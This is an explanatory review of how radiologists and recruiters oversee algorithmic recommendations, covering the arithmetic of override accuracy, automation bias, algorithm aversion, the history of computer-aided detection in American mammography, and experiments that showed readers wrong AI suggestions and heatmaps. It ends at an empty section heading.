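# Human Oversight of AI Recommendations in Medical Imaging and Recruitment

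## What it means for a person to override an algorithm

With a human in the loop, an algorithm recommends and a person makes, or can change, each decision. For example, software scores a mammogram and a radiologist decides whether the woman needs further tests, or software ranks job applicants and a recruiter decides whom to interview. The usual argument for this arrangement is that a person will catch the algorithm's mistakes, which *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) calls a central promise of having a human in the loop. Schoeffer and colleagues add that in practice people often cannot tell whether a recommendation is correct, so they follow some wrong ones and override some right ones.

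A person overrides an algorithm when their final decision differs from its recommendation. A correct override fixes an error by the algorithm, and a wrong override rejects a correct recommendation. The override rate is the share of recommendations that the person does not follow. It is easy to measure, but it does not reliably show whether the person is being vigilant or rubber-stamping the recommendations.

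### One scan and one job application

Software that analyses a routine mammogram may return a number for how suspicious the images look, a mark around a spot, or both. A radiologist can check a mark in seconds by looking at the spot, but a number for the whole examination gives her no particular spot to check. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, suggests that ease of checking may explain why AI support helped in trials of mammography and colonoscopy but not in the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that the review found. That trial did not test this hypothesis.

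When applicants for a call centre job take an online test, the software may return a score, a colour band or a place in a ranked list for each of them. Unlike the other two, a ranked list lets a recruiter follow the software's advice without ever deciding to agree with it. If 300 people apply and she reads only the top 40 profiles, she has followed its advice on the other 260 without looking at any of them.

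It also matters when the radiologist sees the software's output. She may read the images and write down her own grade before seeing the software's. She may have the software's marks on screen while she reads. Or the software may sort the examinations, so that she knows before opening one that it has a high score. Only the first arrangement records her unaided judgment and shows whether she later changed her mind. In the other two, when her final grade matches the software's, no one can tell whether she checked and agreed or just went along.

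Researchers have designed their measures around this difficulty. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a decision-maker picks the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human one, so reliance is undefined when the two agree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) compares each person's first and final answers, and counts switching from a correct first answer to wrong advice as over-reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. For answers with discrete options, the "switch fraction" is how often people change their first answer to adopt the advice. For answers on a scale, the "weight of advice" is how far people move towards the advice. All of these measures require a record of the person's opinion before they see the advice, which a workflow that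 shows the advice first does not provide.

What the person can change also varies. A radiologist can usually ignore an algorithm's mark, and can call back a woman whose images have none. A hiring manager may be free to choose someone from the bottom of the algorithm's list, or may need a director's signature. In live ultrasound scanning, the operator influences the advice beforehand because, as Li and Wang (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, the operator selects the images that the AI receives.

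### The terms of breast screening

MASAI, a large Swedish breast screening trial, randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading, in which two readers assess each mammogram. Under local rules, some cases then go to arbitration, for instance because the two readers disagree, and a further reader or a panel settles them. Recalling a woman means calling her back for further tests.

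In the figures Sánchez collects, readers using standard reading recalled 2.0% of women (an interim figure) and found cancer in 5.0 of every 1,000. Another 1.76 per 1,000 had an interval cancer, which is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom readers call positive. Counting both screen-detected and interval cancers, it was 5.0 out of 6.76, or 74%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom readers call negative, was 98.5%.

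Because so few of the women screened have cancer, accuracy alone is an almost useless measure. Software that labelled every woman healthy would be right more than 99% of the time. Screening studies therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately, and claims in this field that human review "improved accuracy" need closer scrutiny.

Radiologists grade how suspicious a breast image is on a standard scale called BI-RADS. For a completed reading, the scale runs from 1 (nothing to report) to 5 (cancer very likely). A radiologist can give a different grade from the software's without changing the decision to recall the patient, so studies that count changed grades measure a different kind of override from studies that count changed recalls.

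### Four outcomes and a test

For any recommendation there are two things to know: whether the algorithm was right, and whether the person followed it.

| | Person follows | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm right | The right decision stands | Wrong override: the person adds an error |
| Algorithm wrong | The error goes through | Correct override: the person removes an error |

Suppose the choice has only two options, such as recall or no recall, so that rejecting a wrong recommendation always lands on the right answer. Let p be the algorithm's error rate, c the chance that the person overrides a wrong recommendation, and s the chance that the person overrides a right one. Alone, the algorithm is right in a share 1 − p of cases. The person adds c·p through correct overrides and takes away s·(1 − p) through wrong ones, which gives

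final accuracy = (1 − p) + c·p − s·(1 − p).

So overriding raises accuracy only if

c·p > s·(1 − p).

In other words, more than half of the overrides have to be correct. Rearranging the condition gives c/s > (1 − p)/p. If the algorithm errs one time in ten, the person must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. If it errs one time in a hundred, the ratio must exceed ninety-nine. The reviewer has to be more discerning as the algorithm improves, which makes human review harder to rely on as a backstop for very good software.

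Two reviewers can override an algorithm equally often and get different results. Suppose the algorithm is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and each reviewer overrides 100 of its recommendations. The first chooses them at random, so on average she corrects 10 errors and spoils 90 correct recommendations, leaving 820 cases right. The second corrects 60 errors and spoils 40 correct recommendations, leaving 920 right. Their override rate of 10% is compatible with any result from 800 right, if every override is wrong, to 1,000, if every override is correct. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example with a wider range, in which an AI is right 66.7% of the time, people follow it 66.7% of the time, and final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

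Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI designed to be right in 75% of cases. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, correctly in 9.7% of all trials and wrongly in 20.8%. Their final accuracy was therefore about 64%, 11 percentage points below the AI alone. The participants were not experts and nobody's health was at stake, so the sizes of these effects do not carry over to radiologists.

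These people had some ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones, since they overrode 39% of the wrong ones and 28% of the right ones. That is 1.4 times the rate, but with an error rate of 25%, it has to be more than three times for people to override more wrong recommendations than right ones.

Mishra and colleagues also varied the display. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict, while another saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with an explanation. The second group was correct more often (66.9% against 61.8%) but overrode fewer of the AI's errors (35.4% against 43.8%). The separate verdicts seem to have caused the drop in overrides. When the groups with and without explanations were combined, participants who saw separate verdicts overrode 35.8% of the AI's errors, against 41.9% for those who saw only the overall verdict. This difference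 was barely statistically significant, and a test comparing all four groups in the experiment at once did not detect a difference. The drop occurred in cases where the two verdicts agreed, although the AI was no more accurate in those cases than in others. People who saw separate verdicts agreed with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Because the AI was right three times in four, this raised their final accuracy, which would look like better oversight to anyone who measured only accuracy.

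The inequality compares the pair with the algorithm alone. One can also compare the pair with the person alone, and it may do better than one but worse than the other. People usually hope it will do better than both. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

### More than two options, and unequal errors

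Many decisions have more than two options, so a radiologist who rejects a wrong BI-RADS grade may replace it with another wrong one. If q is the chance that the replacement is right, the condition becomes q·c·p > s·(1 − p), which is harder to meet.

When there are many options, it is also harder to distinguish following advice from overriding it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants chose treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a grid of fluid volumes and doses of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Some chose a plan one space away from an advised one. The paper reports that these neighbouring choices helped to preserve the quality of decisions when the advice was poor. A simple tally would count them as overrides, although the advice had clearly shaped them.

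Some errors also do more harm than others. A missed cancer can be fatal, while a false alarm leads to another appointment, some anxiety and perhaps a biopsy. In the earlier example, the reviewer made 60 correct overrides and 40 wrong ones. If the 60 all cancelled false alarms and the 40 all dismissed real cancers, accuracy would still rise by two points, but 40 women would go home with a cancer that the software had found. If one missed cancer counts as much as ten false alarms (a ratio chosen only for illustration), her overrides would prevent 60 units of harm and cause 400.

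Erring toward finding more disease is not always better, though. Li and Wang note that some thyroid cancers would never become clinically important, and that detecting more of them risks unnecessary biopsy and treatment. In hiring, a bad hire harms the employer, whereas much of the harm from a wrongful rejection falls on the applicant. The employer seldom learns of wrongful rejections, because it has no performance records for people it did not hire.

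### Why people follow wrong advice and reject right advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, even when the output is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that imperfect decision aids lead to errors of omission and commission. In an omission error, the person misses something because the aid did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over an unmarked tumour. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong prompt.

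Parasuraman and Manzey explain automation bias largely in terms of attention. Complacency, a closely related failure to monitor a machine well enough, arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Someone with a long worklist gives less attention to what a machine already seems to be checking. Automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

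That last conclusion is strong, and the medical evidence on it is thin. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The course therefore did not fully protect physicians from wrong suggestions, but whether it helped is unknown because the trial had no untrained group. In another experiment in the same review, physicians received identical wrong advice attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. Part of what is called automation bias may be a general readiness to take advice when unsure.

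Under-reliance, the opposite failure, means giving algorithmic advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its first study, 361 participants played business school admissions officers and predicted how well real past applicants had done. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Some participants first saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants and how far off each one was. Then all participants chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants.

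Across the admissions studies, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the real outcomes, compared with 0.16 for the human forecasts. Participants who had watched the model work were still less likely to bet on it than those who had not. This held even among those who had seen it beat the human forecaster, with a statistically significant drop in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison. Watching a human make larger mistakes did not put people off the human in the same way. Dietvorst and colleagues use the term "algorithm aversion" for this tendency to lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after seeing both err.

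Participants in that first study made one choice covering all ten forecasts before seeing any of them. The study therefore measured willingness to use an algorithm at all, which differs considerably from the case-by-case judgement of a radiologist or recruiter. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found in three further studies that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

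*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement, so aversion is not universal. This finding conflicts less with the 2015 experiments than the papers' titles suggest. In those experiments, participants who had not watched the model perform had more confidence in it than in the human forecaster. They became averse to it once they had seen its mistakes, and a radiologist who has used a system for a year has seen many.

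The same people can trust an algorithm too much in some cases and too little in others. The participants who judged used cars followed 61% of the AI's wrong recommendations and rejected 28% of its right ones in the same sitting. Telling them to trust the algorithm less would have led them to catch more of its errors but also to reject more of its good advice.

### What a person needs in order to oversee an algorithm

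Real oversight means a high c and a low s, and putting a person at the end of the process does not by itself produce both. The person first needs independent information, which can come from seeing something the algorithm did not have or from reading the same material with different strengths and weaknesses. A radiologist may know the patient's history, and a recruiter may have met the applicant. Someone who sees only a score has no grounds for disagreeing with it. An explanation of the score is a poor substitute for independent information. Mishra and colleagues point out that their explanation described how the system had reached its advice but added no evidence about the car.

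A person who overrides an algorithm must also be competent on the cases it gets wrong. General skill may not be enough if people and software misread the same images. Individual reviewers also cannot detect some kinds of failure. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw those alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge how the model performed overall.

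Checking a recommendation takes much longer than agreeing with it. A recruiter with 300 applications to clear by Friday will mostly agree, however capable she is, and research on complacency suggests that people monitor automated systems less closely when their workload is heavy.

The person reviewing an algorithm's recommendation also needs the authority to change the outcome. If she needs a written justification and a superior's consent to override the recommendation, but only a click to accept it, she has less authority in practice than her formal role gives her. The law has separate tests for whether she still counts as the decision-maker.

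Finally, the person needs a reason to use all this. Someone who is held responsible for every wrong override, but never for accepting the software's errors, is safest agreeing with it. But according to Sánchez, clinicians may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow an incorrect recommendation, and for disregarding available information if they reject a correct one. Sánchez proposes that hospitals track how often clinicians override AI and audit how well they perform without it, but notes that nobody has yet validated either measure as a safety indicator. A sudden change in the override rate might well be a useful warning, but finding out whether the overrides were right requires following up the cases, through biopsies and later screening rounds in medical imaging and through job performance in recruitment.

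## Computer-aided detection in American mammography, 1998–2015

Computer-aided detection was the first algorithmic advice that radiologists used on a mass scale. American researchers linked mammograms to cancer registries to see which women developed breast cancer within a year of a screen. This let them count the cancers that radiologists missed with and without the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, approved the ImageChecker M1000 in June 1998. The FDA's approval order (1998) describes a computer system that identifies and marks regions of interest on routine screening mammograms, which were then X-ray films. According to CancerNetwork's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System*, a laser converted the film into a digital signal, a computer searched it for suspicious areas, and markers on a video display showed the radiologist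 where they were. The system marked areas to look at again but gave no diagnosis or probability of cancer.

Radiologists often miss a cancer because they see the spot but judge it harmless, and marking the spot then gives them no new information. The designers of computer-aided detection assumed that radiologists miss cancers by overlooking them.

### Two thousand marks for every thousand women

The software caught most cancers by placing many marks, most of them on healthy tissue. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, cite a sensitivity of up to 90% and an average of 2.06 marks per case. If five women in 1,000 have cancer, the software would correctly mark four or five cancers and place roughly 2,000 marks on healthy tissue.

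Marks that could change the outcome were rarer still, because radiologists find most cancers unaided. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, start from the most optimistic estimate, a 20% rise in cancers found. That would be about one extra cancer per 1,000 women, along with 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. To find that cancer without recalling far too many healthy women, a radiologist had to act on the one useful mark and dismiss the thousands of false ones.

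The 20% figure came from a study of 12,860 women by Timothy Freer, who ran a breast centre in Plano, Texas. According to CancerNetwork, he told a radiology meeting that no other new technology had raised his centre's detection rate so much at one time. In studies of this type, the radiologist records one reading before seeing the computer's marks and another after. A strength of this design is that it compares each woman with herself, but it cannot show whether the radiologist searches less carefully the first time because she knows she will see the marks afterwards.

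Laboratory tests were also encouraging. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read old mammograms that included 31 from women who later had interval cancers. They identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings with the software and 32.2% without. With the software, they also recalled more of the healthy women, 23.9% against 16.9%. The software marked ten of the 11 cancers that the first readers should have caught, but only five of the 20 that showed minimal signs.

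### How payment spread the software

Radiologists used computer-aided detection on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for the software. By 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, according to Lehman and colleagues. Medicare paid about $7 per examination and many private insurers paid more than $20, for a total of over $400 million a year. There was still little evidence that women benefited.

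### Seven facilities before and after

In 2007, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a study of everyday practice by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues. It covered 429,345 screening mammograms of 222,135 women at 43 facilities in Washington, Colorado and New Hampshire from 1998 to 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted the ImageChecker during those years, so Fenton's team could compare results at those facilities before and after adoption.

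After the seven facilities adopted the software, their recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, and specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Radiologists sent more women for biopsy, up from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 screens, but found cancer at almost the same rate, 4.15 per 1,000 before and 4.20 after. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but chance could easily explain the difference, since only 156 of the mammograms read with the software came from women with cancer.

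At two marks per woman, screening 1,000 women produces about 2,000 marks. Fenton's figures imply 31 extra recalls among those women, or one for every 65 marks. Radiologists therefore dismissed nearly all the marks on spots they would not have acted on without the software, but the few they accepted led to further tests for about three more women in every hundred.

Fenton's team also compared overall accuracy across all 43 facilities, measured as the chance that a reader correctly tells a mammogram with cancer from one without. Using a statistical model, they estimated this chance at 0.919 without the software and 0.871 with it. This comparison is weaker than the before-and-after one because facilities that buy new software may differ from the rest in ways the model does not capture.

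Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer confined to the milk ducts, rose from 28% to 37% of the cancers that radiologists detected at the seven facilities. The software was good at marking calcifications, the small specks that often accompany this form. The detection rate for invasive cancer did not rise. The shift could reflect earlier detection, but ductal carcinoma in situ is much slower to do harm than invasive cancer.

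### The defenders' replies

The study drew criticism, as AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* reported. One objection was that radiologists need time to learn how to use the marks, and the seven facilities had used the software for only 18 months on average. Fenton's team had rerun the analysis without the first three months at each facility and got similar results, but three months is a short time to learn the software. A later analysis, which NEJM Clinician summarises, covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres up to 2006. It found much less harm than the 2007 study but no benefit, with specificity falling only from 91.9% to 91.4% after adoption and sensitivity unchanged.

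The technology was also changing. In April 2000, the FDA approved a software change that improved the detection of masses and reduced the number of extraneous marks, according to its record *P970058 S006*. Digital mammography was replacing film, so results from 1998 to 2002 might have little relevance to a digital clinic ten years later.

Confounding was harder to rule out. Facilities that adopted the software might have had unusual results beforehand and then drifted back towards the average. Fenton's team pointed out that the adopters started with higher specificity than the other 36 facilities and ended with lower specificity, whereas drift towards the average should not have carried them past it. They conceded that unmeasured factors could still explain the changes.

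Other defenders asked for patience. In an editorial that MDedge quotes, Ferris Hall noted that it took two or three decades of controversy to prove that screening mammography itself saves lives. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, expected the software to become more important if its designers gave more attention to some neglected problems.

### The same radiologists with and without the software

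Lehman and colleagues designed their 2015 study to address these objections. They used only digital mammograms, 625,625 from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. Radiologists had used the software for about four-fifths of these. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations with or without the software. The results did not change when the team excluded each radiologist's first year with the software, so a learning period is unlikely to explain the lack of benefit.

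To account for differences between radiologists, the team separately analyzed 107 who had read mammograms both with and without the software, typically because only some of their sites had it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it, meaning they missed about one cancer in six with it and one in ten without it. Their specificity was about the same either way.

Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. The numbers are also small. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 examinations without the software. If cancer was as common in these as in the study's other unaided examinations, they included about 225 cancers, and the radiologists missed fewer than 25. The confidence interval runs from a large loss of sensitivity to almost none. The sites may also have differed, and radiologists may have used the software more for harder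 cases. The study is good evidence that computer-aided detection did not help in ordinary American practice, but weaker evidence that it made radiologists miss cancers.

Fenton wrote an editorial on the new results, and argued that Medicare should stop paying for the software, as Imaging Technology News (2015) reported.

### Cancers without a mark

A British experiment from 2004 suggests how software that only adds marks could cause a radiologist to miss something. It followed a trial in which 50 film readers judged 180 cases with and without the ImageChecker, which had no significant effect on sensitivity or specificity. The software had left few of the cancers in that trial unmarked, so Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues put together 60 cases with many more software failures for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). Thirty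 of the cases were cancers, and the software had missed 20 of them, either by marking only the wrong places or by marking nothing.

Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged the set with the software's marks and recalled 52% of the cancers. The researchers suspected the cases might be too hard, so they showed the same films without marks to 19 other readers, who recalled 68%.

| Cases | Correct decisions with the software | Correct decisions without it |
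|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers with a mark on the right spot | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with marks only elsewhere | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on any mammogram. When those are excluded, readers still recalled fewer of the unmarked cancers with the software (33%) than without it (54%).

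The researchers could not randomly assign readers to the two groups because they thought of the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with software recalled fewer women in every row of the table, even where the software had marked the cancer correctly. Perhaps they were generally more reluctant to recall women, which might account for nine points of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers, but hardly all of it. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, since the group with software included twice as many radiologists.

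Other reader studies had mixed results. Lehman and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if the software had not marked it, and a larger 2014 study in which the marks had no overall effect on radiologists' readings.

### Dismissing a mark and noticing a missing one

A reader who sees marks on most mammograms learns that a mark means little, and that a mammogram without marks is unusual and probably healthy. In each 60-case set of the original British trial, the software left between six and 11 healthy cases unmarked, but only one or two cancers. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that treating a missing mark as reassurance may even be rational. The same experience with the software can therefore lead a reader both to dismiss marks and to rely on their absence.

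A mark gives the radiologist a place to look, but when the software leaves a cancer unmarked, she has to find it herself and then trust her own judgement over the software's. Recalling a woman because of an unmarked spot is also an override, but a hospital that logged only marks and responses would have no record of omission errors, where the radiologist fails to recall a woman whose cancer the software missed. Its log would show a radiologist who overrides nearly all the advice she gets and is nearly always right to.

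Alberdi and colleagues' 2005 paper also drew on about a month of observing readers at work. Readers in the trial were told to use marks as a cue for attention and to decide on recall independently. Some used them as a second opinion instead. One reader said she would probably have let a case with dense breasts go, but would recall the patient because of the mark. Others took the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall.

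That suggests readers go wrong when deciding, because a reader who has already found something doubtful is more inclined to dismiss it if the software has not marked it. A reader might also stop searching too soon. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* describes both processes in laboratory experiments. Marks seem to draw the search away from other areas, and participants in one experiment more often mistook a cancer for a benign mass when the mark was wrong. Alberdi and colleagues found no evidence in their own data that readers stopped searching early, though they could not rule it out.

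The reassurance was least reliable on the hardest cases. In the British trial, the cancers that the software failed to mark tended to be the ones that readers also missed without it. If readers had acted on every correct mark and otherwise kept to their unaided decisions, their sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points. Instead, when they used the software, they corrected 220 of their unaided decisions on cancers and changed 202 correct ones to wrong ones. Some of these changes must be noise, since experts often reach a different decision when they read the same case again. But when the software's output was correct, readers made more corrections than new errors (147 against 113), and when it was incorrect, they made fewer (73 against 89). The trial found no effect on average, but the software helped readers with some cancers and hindered them with others.

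Current systems, including those in recent European screening trials, are far more accurate than the ImageChecker, so these error rates do not apply to them.

Alberdi and colleagues doubted that readers could ignore the absence of a mark, or that they should if it carries information. They proposed teaching readers how much weight to give it, and occasionally adding fictitious cases with wrong output to the normal workload to remind readers what the software's failures look like. They also suggested tuning the software to be most sensitive to the kinds of cancer that readers tend to miss, even if its average accuracy stayed the same.

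## Experiments that show radiologists wrong AI suggestions

A good AI system makes few mistakes, so researchers studying how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions have to supply them. They can collect cases that a real system got wrong, as the British team did with the ImageChecker in 2004, or invent wrong advice and say that an AI produced it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used invented advice, and its experiment is still the reference point for later work.

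### Twelve wrong grades among forty

Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, each shown with a grade that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each experience group and reports that the very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years of experience.

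| Readers | Right grade after a correct suggestion | Right grade after a wrong suggestion | Right grade across the 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column combines the other two, weighted for 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions. The simulated AI alone would have scored 70%, and only the very experienced group scored higher, by a small margin. On average, an inexperienced reader corrected about two of the 12 wrong suggestions but rejected nearly six of the 28 correct ones. A very experienced reader corrected between five and six wrong suggestions and rejected five correct ones.

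The readers had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the drop from 79.7% to 19.8% presumably combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If an inexperienced reader would have graded half the cases correctly alone, correct suggestions raised her accuracy by about 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by about as much. A wrong grade does not necessarily mean a missed cancer, since some wrong grades leave the recall decision unchanged.

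Experience made more difference when the suggested grade was too high. Inexperienced readers averaged 4.0 on the paper's score for how far readers followed such suggestions, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

Using a simulated AI let the researchers choose which suggestions would be wrong, but invented errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Real software often fails on images that also confuse radiologists, while an invented error may fall on an image with a fairly clear answer. Sánchez notes that nothing in the experiment affected a patient, so the readers may have checked less carefully than they would at work.

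The experiment had to use a high error rate, 30%, because with software that errs once in 100 cases, each radiologist would have had to read about 1,200 mammograms to meet 12 errors. But this rate exaggerates the overall loss of accuracy. If accuracy is 60 percentage points lower when the advice is wrong, errors in 30% of cases lower overall accuracy by 18 points, and errors in 1% of cases lower it by 0.6. The 60-point drop might also vary with the error rate, because someone who has seen software get hundreds of cases right in a row may check it less than someone who has just seen it fail several times in an afternoon. The experiment is strong evidence that wrong suggestions mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in a clinic.

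### Cancers that the software left unmarked

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used cases that commercial software from the company Lunit had actually got wrong, rather than inventing errors. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read the same cases with the software's prompts on screen. Cameras tracked their eye movements.

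The software had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. It had correctly marked 26 cancers and left six healthy cases unmarked. On the 14 cancers it missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (about ten cancers) unaided to 39% (between five and six) with the software.

On the 14 false alarms, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it, meaning that they recalled fewer of the healthy women whom the software had wrongly marked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such woman. Six of the ten readers marked a spot for recall on her mammogram without the software, but only two did when they could see its three prompts.

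Those prompts had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and the software displayed anything that scored 10 or more. A score of 35 may have reassured a radiologist who already found a spot suspicious. If so, the prompt was in effect fairly good advice not to recall the patient, even though it counts as a false alarm in the study. Another possible explanation for both results is that the readers were more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity.

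Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced readers in particular followed suggestions that were too high, which seems to conflict with Taib's finding that false alarms were harmless. But Taib's readers were experienced, and the most experienced group in Dratsch's study was the least influenced by grades that were too high. Taib's readers also saw marked spots, which are easier to check than the whole-mammogram grades in Dratsch's study.

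The eye-tracking results are harder to interpret. When the software had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, compared with 0.47 unaided. On false alarms, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. In remarks quoted in Jeff Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), Taib attributes the missed cancers to reduced search effort. A 6% drop in fixation rate seems a small change to explain why readers missed nearly half the cancers they had found unaided. An average over the whole reading also cannot show whether a reader never looked at the tumour or looked and dismissed it. The second possibility fits the earlier British finding that readers use the absence of a mark when deciding, as well as when searching.

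Focusing on the areas the software marks can also help radiologists. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), another eye-tracking study, radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the cancer is in a marked area, but it leaves less time to find cancer elsewhere.

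Taib and colleagues conclude that makers should set their software to miss as few cancers as possible, since readers seem able to dismiss false alarms. The obvious way to do this is to mark more spots, as older detection software did. AuntMinnie reports that readers spent a median of 25 seconds on cases with no prompts and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. Some of that difference may come from the images, since a mammogram with four suspicious areas probably takes longer to read even without prompts.

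The study used one company's software, and its readers had little experience with AI. Hall quotes an editorial by Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, who worries that radiologists accustomed to a good system might not notice if it became worse after a software update. She advises each institution to test its system regularly on a separate set of local cases.

### Whether heatmaps make errors more persuasive

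A heatmap colours the parts of an image that contributed most to an AI's output. Supporters hope radiologists will use heatmaps to check the AI's advice. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation may instead increase trust without helping anyone tell correct output from incorrect output.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes in detail an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read the same 200 mammography examinations three times, at least a month apart. They worked unaided the first time, with an AI's grades the second time, and with both grades and heatmaps the third time. Without telling the radiologists, the team had moved 30% of the AI's grades up or down by one category, which made the errors plausible.

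When readers saw an altered grade before making their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%), compared with 32 of 180 (17.8%) with heatmaps. The heatmaps therefore did not make errors more persuasive in this experiment. The least experienced readers improved most, from 41.7% to 20.0%. The most experienced followed 30.0% of altered grades without heatmaps and still followed about one in six with them.

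The readers would have given some of these wrong grades without any AI, because it is easy to be off by one category. The comparison between the two AI sessions is more informative, but the heatmap session always came last, after the readers had seen every examination twice, so part of the improvement may come from practice. The effect was also smaller in the team's statistical model, where the odds of following a wrong grade fell by 44%, than in the raw counts, where they fell by 62%.

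Planting errors by altering the grades may have made the heatmaps look more useful than they are. If the team left the heatmaps as the model had produced them, a grade raised from 3 to 4 would have appeared beside the heatmap for a 3, and a careful radiologist could have noticed the mismatch. When a model makes a genuine error, its grade and heatmap come from the same faulty analysis, so the radiologist may have no such clue.

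Other experiments give less reason to trust heatmaps. According to RSNA, the interface that Dratsch and colleagues used could also show a heatmap, but their readers' accuracy was still very low after wrong suggestions. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, four radiologists judged whether 200 suspicious lesions were benign or malignant. A heatmap alone did not make them more accurate, but adding the AI's stated certainty to the heatmap raised their accuracy by 2.8%.

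Radiologists seem to like explanations. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports that all three kinds of explanation it tested made ten specialists more willing to adopt a simulated AI for staging lung cancer. The study measured willingness, and an increase would be a bad sign if the AI's advice were poor. In an opinion piece, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane warns that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment feel more convincing, although his own experiment points the other way.

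### A right grade with the wrong next step

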